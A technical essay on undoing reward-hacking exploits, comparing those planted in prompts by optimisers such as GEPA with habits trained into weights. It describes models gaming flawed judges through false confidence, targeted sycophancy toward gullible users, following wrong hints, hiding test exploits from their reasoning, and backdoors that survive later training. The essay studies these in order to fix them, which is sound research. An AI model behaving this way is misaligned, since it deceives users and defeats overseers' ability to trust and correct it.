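# Undoing Proxy Exploits in Prompts and in Model Weights

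## What it means to undo an exploit in a prompt and in weights

A large language model system stores what it has learned in two places. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that nobody can read like instructions. The other is the text and code that developers put around the model, which *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. The scaffold includes the system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every call to the model, and the code that carries out the model's tool requests and extracts its final answer.

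Developers can improve such a system by editing the scaffold or by training the weights further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses so that it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, some measure scores them, and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

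Whichever part they change, they need a measure of success, and it is usually a proxy, a stand-in for what they care about. A test suite is a proxy for working software, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) is a proxy for helpfulness. An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that raises the proxy score without serving the real goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces exploits to compression, the reduction of many-dimensional human goals to a single score. A sound argument and a fabricated one can then receive the same score, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, strong optimisation will tend to find it.

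### A support assistant in two versions

Suppose a company runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. Nobody has time to check every answer, so a second language model, the judge, reads each reply and scores it from 0 to 10. The judge scores confident wording too highly. A customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the assistant has access to a record that the company has sent the money, but not to the bank's processing time. The judge gives a 6 to a reply that states the usual range of three to ten days and says the exact date is unknown, and a 9 to a reply that promises the money by Friday.

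Some judges do have this flaw. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had a language model rewrite each one in more confident wording and again in more hesitant wording, without changing the scientific content. Six language models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the hesitant one higher, between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest ratio, accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hesitant version for 2.8%.

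Most of this effect seems to come from reviewers penalising hesitant wording. The hesitant rewrites had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the original papers, and all six reviewers scored them significantly below the originals. Only two scored the confident rewrites significantly above the originals. An optimiser working against such a judge would probably raise its score more by cutting hedges than by adding emphasis.

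Other graders also favor confident answers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) benchmarks language models that assess job candidates, and confident answers averaged 3.276 while hedged ones averaged 2.610. Tests that mark answers only right or wrong have a related fault, because a guess might earn a point but an honest "don't know" never does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the evaluations on popular leaderboards and finds only one that gives even minimal credit for stating uncertainty.

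In version A of the example, the company leaves the weights alone and runs a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes edits to the system prompt and keeps those that raise the judge's score. After many rounds the prompt is forty lines long. One line, "look up the order before answering", is a real improvement. Another, "never express doubt", causes a prompt-level exploit, meaning that the behaviour comes from instructions, examples, memory or scaffold code rather than from changed weights.

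In version B, the company leaves the prompt unchanged and trains the weights by RL against the same judge. The assistant now looks up orders first, but it also sounds certain when it has no grounds to be. This is a weight-level habit, an exploit that the model shows without any instruction because training changed its parameters.

Both versions have real counterparts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system where one prompt revision raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The evidence for version B goes back to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently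 favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was bad. Models trained on human preferences also stated higher confidence than the SFT models they started from. The models in that comparison were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and are now old, but the mechanism is the same as in the example.

### What an engineer can do in each case

Someone at the company notices the false promises. In version A, the engineer reads the prompt and finds the line. To check whether the line causes the false promises, the engineer runs the assistant on the same few hundred customer messages with and without it. If the false promises stop without the line, the engineer deletes it and keeps the advice about looking up orders.

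The deletion test is useful even when training has changed the weights. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models with an extra sentence in the prompt that pointed towards a loophole, and the models exploited the loophole at rates near 100%. The exploit almost disappeared when the sentence was removed at test time, so the behaviour still depended on the prompt. Knowing that a model was trained is therefore not enough to tell a weight-level habit from a prompt-level exploit. That requires checking whether the behaviour appears without the instruction.

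In version B there is no line to find. The engineer can load the checkpoint saved before the RL run, or can train the current weights further with a better reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) sets out four ways of doing the latter, all of which start from an estimate of how much of the reward comes from legitimate features and how much from exploitable ones:

- reward only the legitimate part;
- subtract a penalty for the exploitable part;
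- set a ceiling on the exploitable part, with a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds it;
- sample several answers to each prompt and select the one that the corrected reward ranks highest.

Each of these, unlike reading a prompt, requires an estimate that separates good features from bad ones. In the example, that means telling earned confidence from unearned confidence.

Leng and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then ran RL from the SFT checkpoint. With Llama3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RL. This repaired the training process, but the new run began before the overconfidence had set in, so it leaves open whether the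 habit could have been trained out of the finished model.

One could also add "say so when you are unsure" to the prompt in version B, which takes little effort and may well work. But the habit remains in the weights, so the correction lasts only as long as the added text stays in the prompt.

### Three senses of undoing

Whether the engineer has undone the exploit depends on what "undone" means. Suppose that in both versions optimisation raised the share of questions the assistant answers correctly from 60% to 70%, and the share of replies with unwarranted certainty from 10% to 45%. (These figures are invented too.) Below, *q* is the share of correct answers and *h* is the exploit rate, with subscript 0 before optimisation, 1 after it, and 2 after the repair.

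Exact restoration returns the whole system to a stored earlier state, so *q*₂ = *q*₀ (here 60%) and *h*₂ = *h*₀ (here 10%). A and B tie in this sense, because old prompts and old checkpoints are both files that a computer can copy back without error. A checkpoint is much larger and someone must have kept it, but those are matters of storage. *ChronoMem* (2026) provides exact restoration for the memory that an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) writes for itself. Every write creates a version, and after a rollback the agent can read only what the restored version contains. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) notes more generally that where a system stores a change is independent of how long the change lasts. An external memory can persist without any training, and a developer can keep or reset a weight update.

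Restoring the old behaviour exactly requires restoring the *whole* system. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) points out that selecting an older set of text files does not reverse any training that happened in the meantime. The weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) and the decoding settings must also be the same, and execution must be deterministic. If the company in version A had moved to a newer model since it saved the old prompt, restoring that prompt would create a combination that had never run before. So would running an old checkpoint with a new prompt.

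Restoring an earlier prompt or earlier weights discards everything learned since. In one experiment by Hebbar and colleagues, on classifying Chinese criminal charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy by 36.5 percentage points to 50.0%, and training the weights then raised it to 70.1%. If the scaffold edits had introduced an exploit, restoring the original scaffold and weights would have discarded both gains. If the training had introduced it, restoring the earlier weights would have lowered accuracy by 20.1 points.

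Selective removal means removing the exploit while keeping the legitimate gains that came with it. *h*₂ should be close to *h*₀ and *q*₂ close to *q*₁, which for the assistant means about 10% and 70%. At least in principle, this can be done more directly in a prompt than in weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which describes a method for building long instruction texts from experience, claims that people can selectively unlearn outdated or incorrect entries because the texts are readable. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll propose the same for exploits, deleting the exploitative instructions from an optimised prompt and keeping the useful ones. A reader may well spot an exploit in the written reasoning of an RL-trained model too, but Biddulph and Carroll see no direct mechanism for editing it out while retaining the legitimate improvements.

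Removing an exploit selectively requires attribution, which means finding out which change caused the behaviour. In version A, the engineer has forty candidates and can test them one at a time. In version B, the RL run shifted a vast number of parameters together, and Wahi lists the difficulty of tracing a behaviour to a particular training intervention among the risks of optimising weights. Attribution can also be hard in a prompt. The optimiser may have added ten sample replies that all sound certain, and the model may keep imitating them after "never express doubt" is deleted. The same change can also produce both an exploit and a real gain. If the ban on doubt also stopped the assistant from rambling, and customers followed the shorter answers better, deleting the line would lose that benefit.

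Removal is durable if it holds on new inputs and after further ordinary training, meaning training for other purposes without the flawed judge. (If the company keeps optimising against the same judge, the overconfidence will probably return in both versions, and the judge needs fixing.) In version A, removal should be durable because the weights never acquired the habit from this optimisation, so later training has no such habit to revive. In version B, further training may have reduced overconfidence only on the sort of message the engineer trained on. A question about a warranty or next month's routine update might bring it back. Wang and colleagues report that some misbehaviour that grows out of reward hacking survives subsequent safety training.

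Deleting the line from version A's prompt removes only the overconfidence that the line added. The model was trained before the company wrote the prompt, and if that training used human preferences, Leng and colleagues' results suggest that the model may already have been overconfident. Biddulph and Carroll ran into this problem in a word-puzzle task whose grader rewarded the model for confidently asserting that its own work was correct. In an early version, the model often left out the self-criticism that the task asked for, even before any optimisation. An optimised prompt need not mention an exploit that the model already performs unprompted, so an engineer who finds nothing wrong in the prompt has learned little about the weights.

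### The claim to test

Developers can restore a stored checkpoint as exactly as a stored prompt, despite the common claim that text is trivially reversible and weights are not. Any difference must therefore lie in attribution (tracing the exploit to its source), selectivity (removing it without losing the legitimate gains) and durability (keeping it from returning under new inputs and further ordinary training). The claim to test is that, when the same flawed proxy has produced the same exploit at the same rate, developers can do all three more reliably for an exploit in a prompt than for one in the weights.

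Evidence against this claim would include a cleaned prompt that still produced the exploit, or a short training run that permanently removed a weight-level habit without reducing quality. Ideally, someone would build versions A and B from the same model, task and judge, repair both, and then continue training both. Without that experiment, we have to rely on several kinds of evidence that bear on different parts of the claim.

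Formal arguments can establish what deletion or retraining guarantees under stated assumptions, but not how often real systems meet those assumptions. Experiments on optimised prompts are the most direct test of selectivity for version A, because researchers can measure *h* and *q* before and after editing the text. The cleanest experiments on durability in weights plant a backdoor, a behaviour that researchers train to appear only when a particular input pattern is present. Researchers then know exactly what to look for after later training, but a planted behaviour may be more or less persistent than one that a model learned from a reward. Experiments on reward-learned exploits are closer to version B, but it is harder to be sure that the behaviour is gone in every context.

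Research on unlearning, meaning training or editing that aims to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour, can distinguish removing the material from hiding it. The usual check is relearning, in which the model is trained a little further. If the material comes back, the weights probably still held it. Incident reports from deployed models have no control group, but they can show what developers did under pressure, including whether they tried a selective repair or simply loaded the last good checkpoint.

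## Formal reasons why deleting text and retraining weights differ

A language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the preceding text. Wahi writes this probability as *q*₀(*y* | *p*, *x*), where *p* is the prompt, *x* is the customer's message and *y* is the reply. The policy is the set of these probabilities for all messages and replies. With the weights fixed, the prompt alone determines the policy. If *p*₀ was the prompt before optimisation and *p*₁ the prompt after it, replacing *p*₁ with *p*₀ restores *q*₀(*y* | *p*₀, *x*) for every message, including untested ones. The engineer does not need to know what the exploit was or whether there was one.

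### A prompt's effect disappears with the prompt

One might object that a prompt changes a model in much the same way as training does. There is an exact sense in which this is true. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analysed the transformer block, the repeated unit of most large language models. Inside the block, an attention layer collects information from the context and passes a vector to a small network, whose first layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix *W*. Suppose the vector is *a* without a certain line of the prompt and *a* + δ with it. The first layer then computes *W*(*a* + δ). It would compute the same thing without the line if its weights were *W* + Δ*W*, where

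Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*δ, the missing term, so a line in a prompt has the same effect as a small weight update. But the hardware never computes or stores that update, and the matrix in memory is still *W*. Without the line, δ and Δ*W* are both zero.

Deleting one line is less predictable than restoring the whole prompt. The vector δ is the difference that a line makes *given all the other lines*. Removing one line of forty gives exactly the policy that the remaining thirty-nine produce, but the company may never have run those thirty-nine together. An instruction to keep replies short, for example, might have worked well only alongside the ban on expressing doubt. The engineer still has to test the shortened prompt.

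### Training does not label its changes

Training replaces the weights θ₀ with θ₁ = θ₀ + Δ. A company that stored either θ₀ or Δ can undo the whole change. Undoing only the unwanted part would require separating it from the wanted part, but Δ can be split into two vectors in infinitely many ways, and an ordinary training run doesn't record which split is right.

In version B of the support assistant, the judge gives a single score to a reply that looks up the order and then falsely promises the money by Friday. If the score is high, the RL step makes both the lookup and the false promise more likely, and it does so by adjusting the same parameters. Saving each step's changes separately would not make them possible to undo cleanly. Each step starts from weights that include the earlier changes, so subtracting step 200 would leave its effects on the updates from step 201 onwards.

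This dependence on history also limits unlearning. The usual ideal is retrain equivalence, where the repaired model behaves like one trained on everything except the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch meets this ideal but takes too much compute, so many practical methods use only gradients computed on the data to forget (the forget set). *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that such methods cannot reach the ideal in general. The proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, which takes steps that increase the loss on that set. Their predictions on new inputs move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so the two models cannot both end up close to the ideal retrained model.

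The exponential rate comes largely from gradient ascent, which at every step magnifies any difference between the models along the forget set's directions. Nobody would run it for that long in practice, but Yu and colleagues also saw divergence after one epoch of unlearning in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets, placing a set of safe refusals at a different point in the sequence each time, and then unlearned the refusals. The effect on school mathematics accuracy varied by over 20% with the order. Models that learned the refusals last usually forgot them most slowly. For the smallest Llama under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 7.9 when the refusals came first and by only 0.18 when they came last.

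The proof does not cover methods that also train on the data to keep, or that prepare for unlearning during the original training. Even so, its situation is easier than version B because it starts with a separate set of data to forget. In version B, some of the replies that taught the assistant to sound certain also taught it to look up orders.

Penalising bad outputs directly also causes what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, in which each penalty moves probability away from unlikely alternatives and towards those that are already likely. If the company penalises "by Friday", probability may move to "by the end of the week".

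### How ordinary training acts on an exploit

Suppose the company does nothing about the overconfidence and simply continues with ordinary training. A short derivation gives a first estimate of what happens. Let *P* be the probability that the model shows the exploit when its condition arises, and define the exploit loss as *L* = −ln *P*, so that a low loss means a strong exploit. Let *g* be the gradient of *L*, the direction in weight space in which the exploit loss rises fastest. The ordinary training has a loss of its own, with gradient *b*, and each step moves the weights by −η*b*, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the displacement, so

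change in *L* ≈ *g* · (−η*b*) = −η(*g* · *b*).

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) uses this estimate to analyse planted backdoors. If *g* · *b* is positive, ordinary training lowers both losses and strengthens the exploit. If it is negative, ordinary training weakens the exploit. If the two gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and ordinary training leaves the exploit unchanged, however much the model improves at other tasks.

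To get a sense of the sizes, let both gradients have length 1, so that *g* · *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, and hold them constant for 1,000 steps at η = 0.01. The loss then changes by −10 times the cosine. An exploit that starts at *P* = 0.95 ends up as follows:

| Cosine between *g* and *b* | Change in exploit loss | Final probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
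| −0.01 | +0.1 | about 0.86 |
| −0.1 | +1 | about 0.35 |
| −1 (training aimed straight at the exploit) | +10 | about 0.00004 |

In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random update of unit length has a squared overlap of about *d*/*n* with any fixed *d*-dimensional subspace of an *n*-dimensional weight space. For a single direction in a model with 7 billion parameters, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.000012. With a cosine of −0.000012, the exploit in the example would still have a probability of 0.9499 after the 1,000 steps. Real gradients are not random, so actual results may differ from this baseline.

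A deliberate repair also depends on how gradients overlap. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's formula for how a training step on one message changes the log-probability of a reply to another. The change depends on the inner products between the model's gradients on the two messages. Teaching the assistant to admit doubt about refunds should therefore carry over to warranty questions only to the extent that training on the two kinds of message changes the same parameters. The formula applies directly only to the first token (word or word fragment) of a reply, because each later token also depends on the ones before it.

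### Where the linear estimate fails

The gradients cannot stay constant, because with a cosine of +0.01 the calculation above would then raise the exploit's probability from 0.95 to 1.05. In practice, *g* shrinks as *P* approaches 1. In a simple model with two possible replies, *P* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), where *z* is the log-odds of the exploit. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is then −(1 − *P*), so at *P* = 0.95 it is a twentieth of what it is when *P* is near zero. If ordinary training pushes *z* down by the same totals as before, 0.1 and 1, the exploit's probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.945 and 0.87, instead of 0.86 and 0.35. The constant-gradient figures therefore overstate how fast a well-established exploit erodes, at least in this model. Zhan and colleagues also found that stronger backdoors survived SFT better. They describe their estimate as local, and it does not predict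 a full training run or the effects of RL.

Other work suggests that the linear estimate can err in the opposite direction. Developers often find that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, weakens a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Near-orthogonality would seem to rule this out. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to curvature. Over a training time *t*, the weights move by approximately

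−*tb* + (*t*²/2)*Hb*,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Even if *b* is orthogonal to the directions that control refusals, *Hb* need not be. Displacement in those directions then grows with *t*², and the damage grows with the square of the displacement, hence with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen.

That law is a lower bound for early training, and it holds only if the curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small models that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions. Overlap with those directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but not when they trained small add-on matrices instead. They did not measure the curvature term because it required too much computation. They studied refusals, which developers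 want to keep. The same drift might wear away an unwanted exploit, but that is an extrapolation from their results.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise finds that gradient conflict is sufficient but not necessary for benign fine-tuning to break refusals. According to the paper, the model's internal representation of what is unsafe survives the fine-tuning, and the damage is in late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. If exploits behave similarly, ordinary training could stop an exploit from appearing while leaving most of what produces it in the weights.

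Exact results for simpler models disagree. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that if the loss is strongly convex, enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor, and that stronger poisoning takes more steps to remove. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, so training on clean data reaches that point wherever it starts.

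Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models with more parameters than data, where the loss is flat in many directions. The model learns one task fully and then a second. It is guaranteed to retain the first task for all labels only if every principal angle between the two tasks' input spaces is 0 or 90 degrees. Principal angles measure how far two subspaces point in the same directions. After one pass through both tasks, forgetting can be greatest at 45 degrees. The 90-degree case corresponds to the orthogonal gradients above. The 0-degree case relies on the assumption that a single model fits both tasks. A targeted repair deliberately breaks that assumption, because it trains the model to give different answers to the messages that trigger the exploit.

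Large language models are probably closer to the second setting, since a fine-tuning dataset leaves most directions in weight space unconstrained. An exploit can persist in those directions indefinitely, so further training on clean data may not remove it.

### Reinforcement learning and rare conditions

RL cannot directly punish a reply that the model never produces during training, because such a reply gets no score. This matters most for exploits that appear only under a rare condition. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise whenever a customer mentions a particular discontinued product, which happens once per million messages. A training run with 100,000 sampled messages has a (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%, chance of including no such message. The company would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the condition even once, and one penalty might not change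 much.

Rare replies raise the same difficulty as rare messages. A language model normally assigns every possible reply a positive probability. But as Wahi notes, a behaviour can have positive probability and still be too rare to find with any practical number of samples.

By this argument, RL will probably never punish the exploit directly, but the exploit still may not survive, because each update changes shared parameters and the term −η(*g* · *b*) applies to RL steps too. For example, penalising false promises about refunds may reduce false promises about the discontinued product. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, however, RL on ordinary tasks left most of the remaining backdoor behaviour in place. A developer who knows the condition can include it in the training messages, so the difficulty is greatest for exploits that nobody has noticed.

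Testing a prompt on a few hundred messages would miss a once-in-a-million exploit just as easily. But restoring the old prompt removes the exploit even if nobody has observed it. A reader may also notice the exploit in the prompt's text if the optimiser wrote an instruction about the discontinued product, although some instructions cause exploits that their wording does not suggest.

### Wahi's comparison of weights, selection and text

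Developers can also raise a proxy score without changing the weights or the prompt. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* replies to each message and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. Switching selection off restores the earlier policy exactly, because the model itself never changed. Wahi compares all three methods. In the table, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one policy's probabilities are from another's and is zero when the two are identical.

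| | Weights | Selection | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers change | The model's parameters | Which sampled reply the system returns | Instructions, examples or memory |
| What persists | A checkpoint | The scorer and the selection rule | A versioned text |
| Usual limits on the search | Computing power, data, KL | Samples per message, ranking cost | Search cost, length, number of edits and examples |
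| How to limit the change in behaviour | A penalty on KL or something similar | A proven KL bound for a given *n* | Measured divergence or tests of behaviour |
| What people can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choices among them | Each added, removed or revised line |
| Main caveat | Being able to represent a behaviour does not mean learning it | More samples expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can have a large effect |

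The rows on what persists and what people can inspect are directly relevant to undoing an exploit. Wahi's theorems instead concern how large an exploit can become. They use the proxy gap, which is a policy's average proxy score minus its average true score.

The distance bound limits how far the gap can grow as the policy moves away from the baseline. If the judge's error on any single reply lies within a range of width *M*, and the new policy has a KL of *d* from the baseline, the gap changes by at most *M*√(*d*/2). With *M* = 1, the bound is 0.1 when *d* = 0.02 and about 0.56 for best-of-four selection, where *d* can be as high as ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. An RL run with a KL penalty limits *d* directly. A cap on the number of prompt edits does not, because one line can transform a model's behaviour and a long addition may barely affect it.

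Under the inclusion result, if method B can produce every policy that method A can, then the largest gap available to B is at least as large as the largest available to A. Training weights could therefore produce exploits at least as bad as prompting can, if for every prompt there were a setting of the weights that reproduced its effect. The equivalence that Dherin and colleagues prove does not establish this condition, because their Δ*W* differs from one token to the next, whereas a trained model uses the same weights for every token. Even where inclusion holds, an optimiser with more policies to search may fail to find an exploit that a simpler method reaches quickly.

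A method that moves the policy only slightly can be more dangerous than one that moves it far. Wahi gives an example with three possible replies, each with a baseline probability of one third. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Method A can move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL of 0.280. Method B can move only to 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15, a KL of 0.013. Yet B's largest gap between proxy score and true value is 0.4, compared with 1/3 for A, because B can make the second reply more likely. A's move makes that reply less likely, so its gap is largest at the baseline.

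A second example has five possible replies and uses a tightly limited policy family to represent prompts. When the proxy overvalues rare, bad replies, this family reaches a final true score of 0.603, compared with 0.398 for a flexible stand-in for weight training and about 0.100 for selection. When the proxy instead overvalues a bad reply that is already common, the prompt-like family's true score falls to 0.042, far below the baseline's 0.3085, while its proxy score rises to 0.870. Wahi therefore offers no universal ranking of weights, selection and text. All of these figures are calculated exactly from invented distributions, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models.

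## Experiments that remove exploits from optimised prompts

Restoring a whole earlier prompt brings back the earlier policy, but deleting part of an optimised prompt may not. Biddulph and Carroll tested this by using an optimiser to write system prompts against flawed rewards, removing the exploitative parts and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards.

### How GEPA evolves a prompt

The optimiser they used comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). It relies on two language models: an executor, which does the task under a system prompt, and an optimiser model, which rewrites that prompt. GEPA repeats four steps:

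1. The executor answers a batch of training examples under the current prompt.
2. A reward function scores each answer.
3. The optimiser model reads the examples, answers and scores, diagnoses in words what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt.
4. GEPA tests the new prompt, keeps the best prompts so far, and continues from them.

GEPA can keep more than one prompt as "best". It keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats in every respect, and combines lessons from them. A prompt that does well only on refund questions can therefore still contribute a line to a later prompt.

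In the support assistant example, the optimiser model can exploit the judge's flaw without being told about it. It only needs to detect that confident replies score higher and add "never express doubt" to the prompt.

A company might well choose GEPA, a prompt optimiser, for its performance alone. Agrawal and colleagues found that it beat GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, by an average of 6 percentage points across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer sampled attempts.

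The executor's weights never change, so anything it learns from one round to the next must come through the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll argue that an exploit learned this way should therefore appear in the prompt in plain English. However, this reasoning shows only that the prompt's text must cause the exploit, and experiments are needed to check whether the text also describes it.

### Three rewards with known flaws

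Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The proxy rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows 80% of the answers. If it answers honestly, its true score is 80%, but its proxy score is about 40% because it scores almost nothing on the hinted half. Following every hint would raise its proxy score to 90% and lower its true score to 40%.

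In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users tell the model about false or speculative beliefs, such as that the tiles in their home are tracking them. The model also sees notes from past conversations, which show whether each user followed AI advice without question or checked it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, so the model earns more reward if it works out who is gullible and confirms only their delusions.

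Word Chain is the word-puzzle task described earlier, and the most similar of the three to the support assistant. The model builds a chain such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase, and then criticises its own work. A language model reads the criticism before grading the chain. If the model honestly points out a weak link, the grader may reject that link, so the grading rewards the model for sounding confident.

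### How often the text reveals the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA-prompted models with RL-trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates. They checked whether the optimised GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A "significant majority" of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it. In all three tasks, the RL-trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently.

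One optimised prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly tells the executor to search the user's history for signs of scepticism or trust, then debunk a sceptic's suspicion or confirm a believer's, and supplies suitable vocabulary for each. The RL-trained models' reasoning only sometimes included an admission that they did not share the user's belief, and very rarely included any mention of choosing the answer according to how trusting the user was.

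The choice of tasks favours prompts in this comparison. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without writing out any reasoning. They expect coding exploits to show up in the chain of thought more often, because those take planning, but this may be too optimistic. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), RL on coding tasks taught four models to exploit the tests, and when the system prompt forbade this, their reasoning often hid or disguised the exploits. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also describe RL-trained models that exploit a reward without revealing it in their reasoning.

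The comparison is also between one prompt and many transcripts. A prompt passes the check if it describes the exploit anywhere, whereas each transcript covers a single answer. This is still an advantage of prompts for an engineer, who can read the whole prompt before deployment but may find nothing about a rare input in the transcripts until that input occurs.

### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll use a method they call prompt sanitisation, in which a language model deletes the parts of the optimised prompt that describe the exploit and leaves the rest. After sanitisation, the exploit rate generally fell, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, the post that accompanies their paper, gives the direction of these changes but no rates, so it does not show how close the exploit rate came to its level before optimisation.

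A rise in true reward also does not by itself show that only the exploit was removed. In the invented Hinted MMLU example, the exploiting prompt has a true score of 40%. Restoring the original prompt would raise the score to 80% without keeping anything that GEPA had learned. The sanitised prompt has preserved a legitimate gain only if it scores above 80%, so it should be compared with the original prompt. Biddulph and Carroll claim in their abstract that the legitimate gains survive.

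The post also works through an example of sanitisation. Biddulph and Carroll first shortened the Targeted Sycophancy prompt by removing the parts that did not contribute to reward, and then sanitised it. The text that remained told the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience or stress, and to make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. All the sorting of users by gullibility had gone. (In their actual experiments they did not combine shortening with sanitisation, so this is an illustration and not a measured result.)

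The instruction in that cleaned prompt no longer exploits the reward, but it is still overfitted to the training examples, in which every user's belief is false or speculative. A user who had correctly worked out that their employer was monitoring their laptop might get the same dismissal.

Automatic shortening can delete useful instructions because it uses the flawed reward to decide what to keep. If the support assistant's prompt had included the line "say so when the bank's processing time is unknown", that line would not have raised the judge's score, and a shortening program would probably have cut it. Engineers who use such a program should check its deletions against something other than the judge.

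### What sanitisation missed

In a few cases the sanitising model deleted the main description of an exploit and left behind text that still induced it. Exploitation fell but did not stop. Biddulph and Carroll give three kinds of example:

- Sample answers can demonstrate an exploit that no instruction mentions.
- In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that seemed to grade the model against a certain answer. The line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy that answer more often.
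- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's belief with pseudoscience.

The last two read like harmless advice about role and style. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could still notice such oddities, since each optimisation run yields only one prompt. That seems plausible for these lines, though testing human readers would have strengthened their argument.

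Testing each line by deletion would catch many remnants that reading misses, but it can miss lines that have the same effect. Suppose that "never express doubt" and a set of confident sample replies are each enough to make the support assistant overconfident. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tests one line at a time will conclude that neither is responsible. A prompt of forty lines has 40 single deletions to test, 780 pairs and about a trillion possible subsets. It takes fewer tests to start from the original prompt and add the new lines back one at a time until the exploit appears. This finds at least one responsible line in forty tests or fewer, provided that the full set of lines produces the exploit.

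Reading an optimised prompt and deleting the exploits in it also does not remove an exploit that was there before optimisation, as in the early version of Word Chain. Biddulph and Carroll fixed that task by requiring a list of reasons why each phrase might be invalid. They conclude that measuring what a reward encourages may require a starting model that does not already exploit it. An engineer can at least measure the exploit rate under the original prompt first. If that rate is 30%, the engineer should not expect cleaning the optimised prompt to bring it to zero.

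GEPA also fell short of RL in two of the three tasks, where no optimised prompt earned as much reward, despite GEPA's good results on Agrawal and colleagues' tasks. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA's few large edits may miss what many small weight updates find. Either way, RL found something in those two tasks that no optimised prompt captured. If that included exploits, the sanitisation results don't show how easily they could be removed from a prompt.

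Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by giving GEPA sample answers from an RL-trained teacher, and this helped even without the teacher's reasoning. The company in version B could use the same technique to have GEPA write a prompt from the overconfident assistant's replies, then read the prompt to learn something about what the model learned from RL. Sanitising that prompt would not change the trained weights, but the company could run the cleaned prompt on the model from before the RL run and might keep some of the gains.

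### The production prompt with the judge's vocabulary

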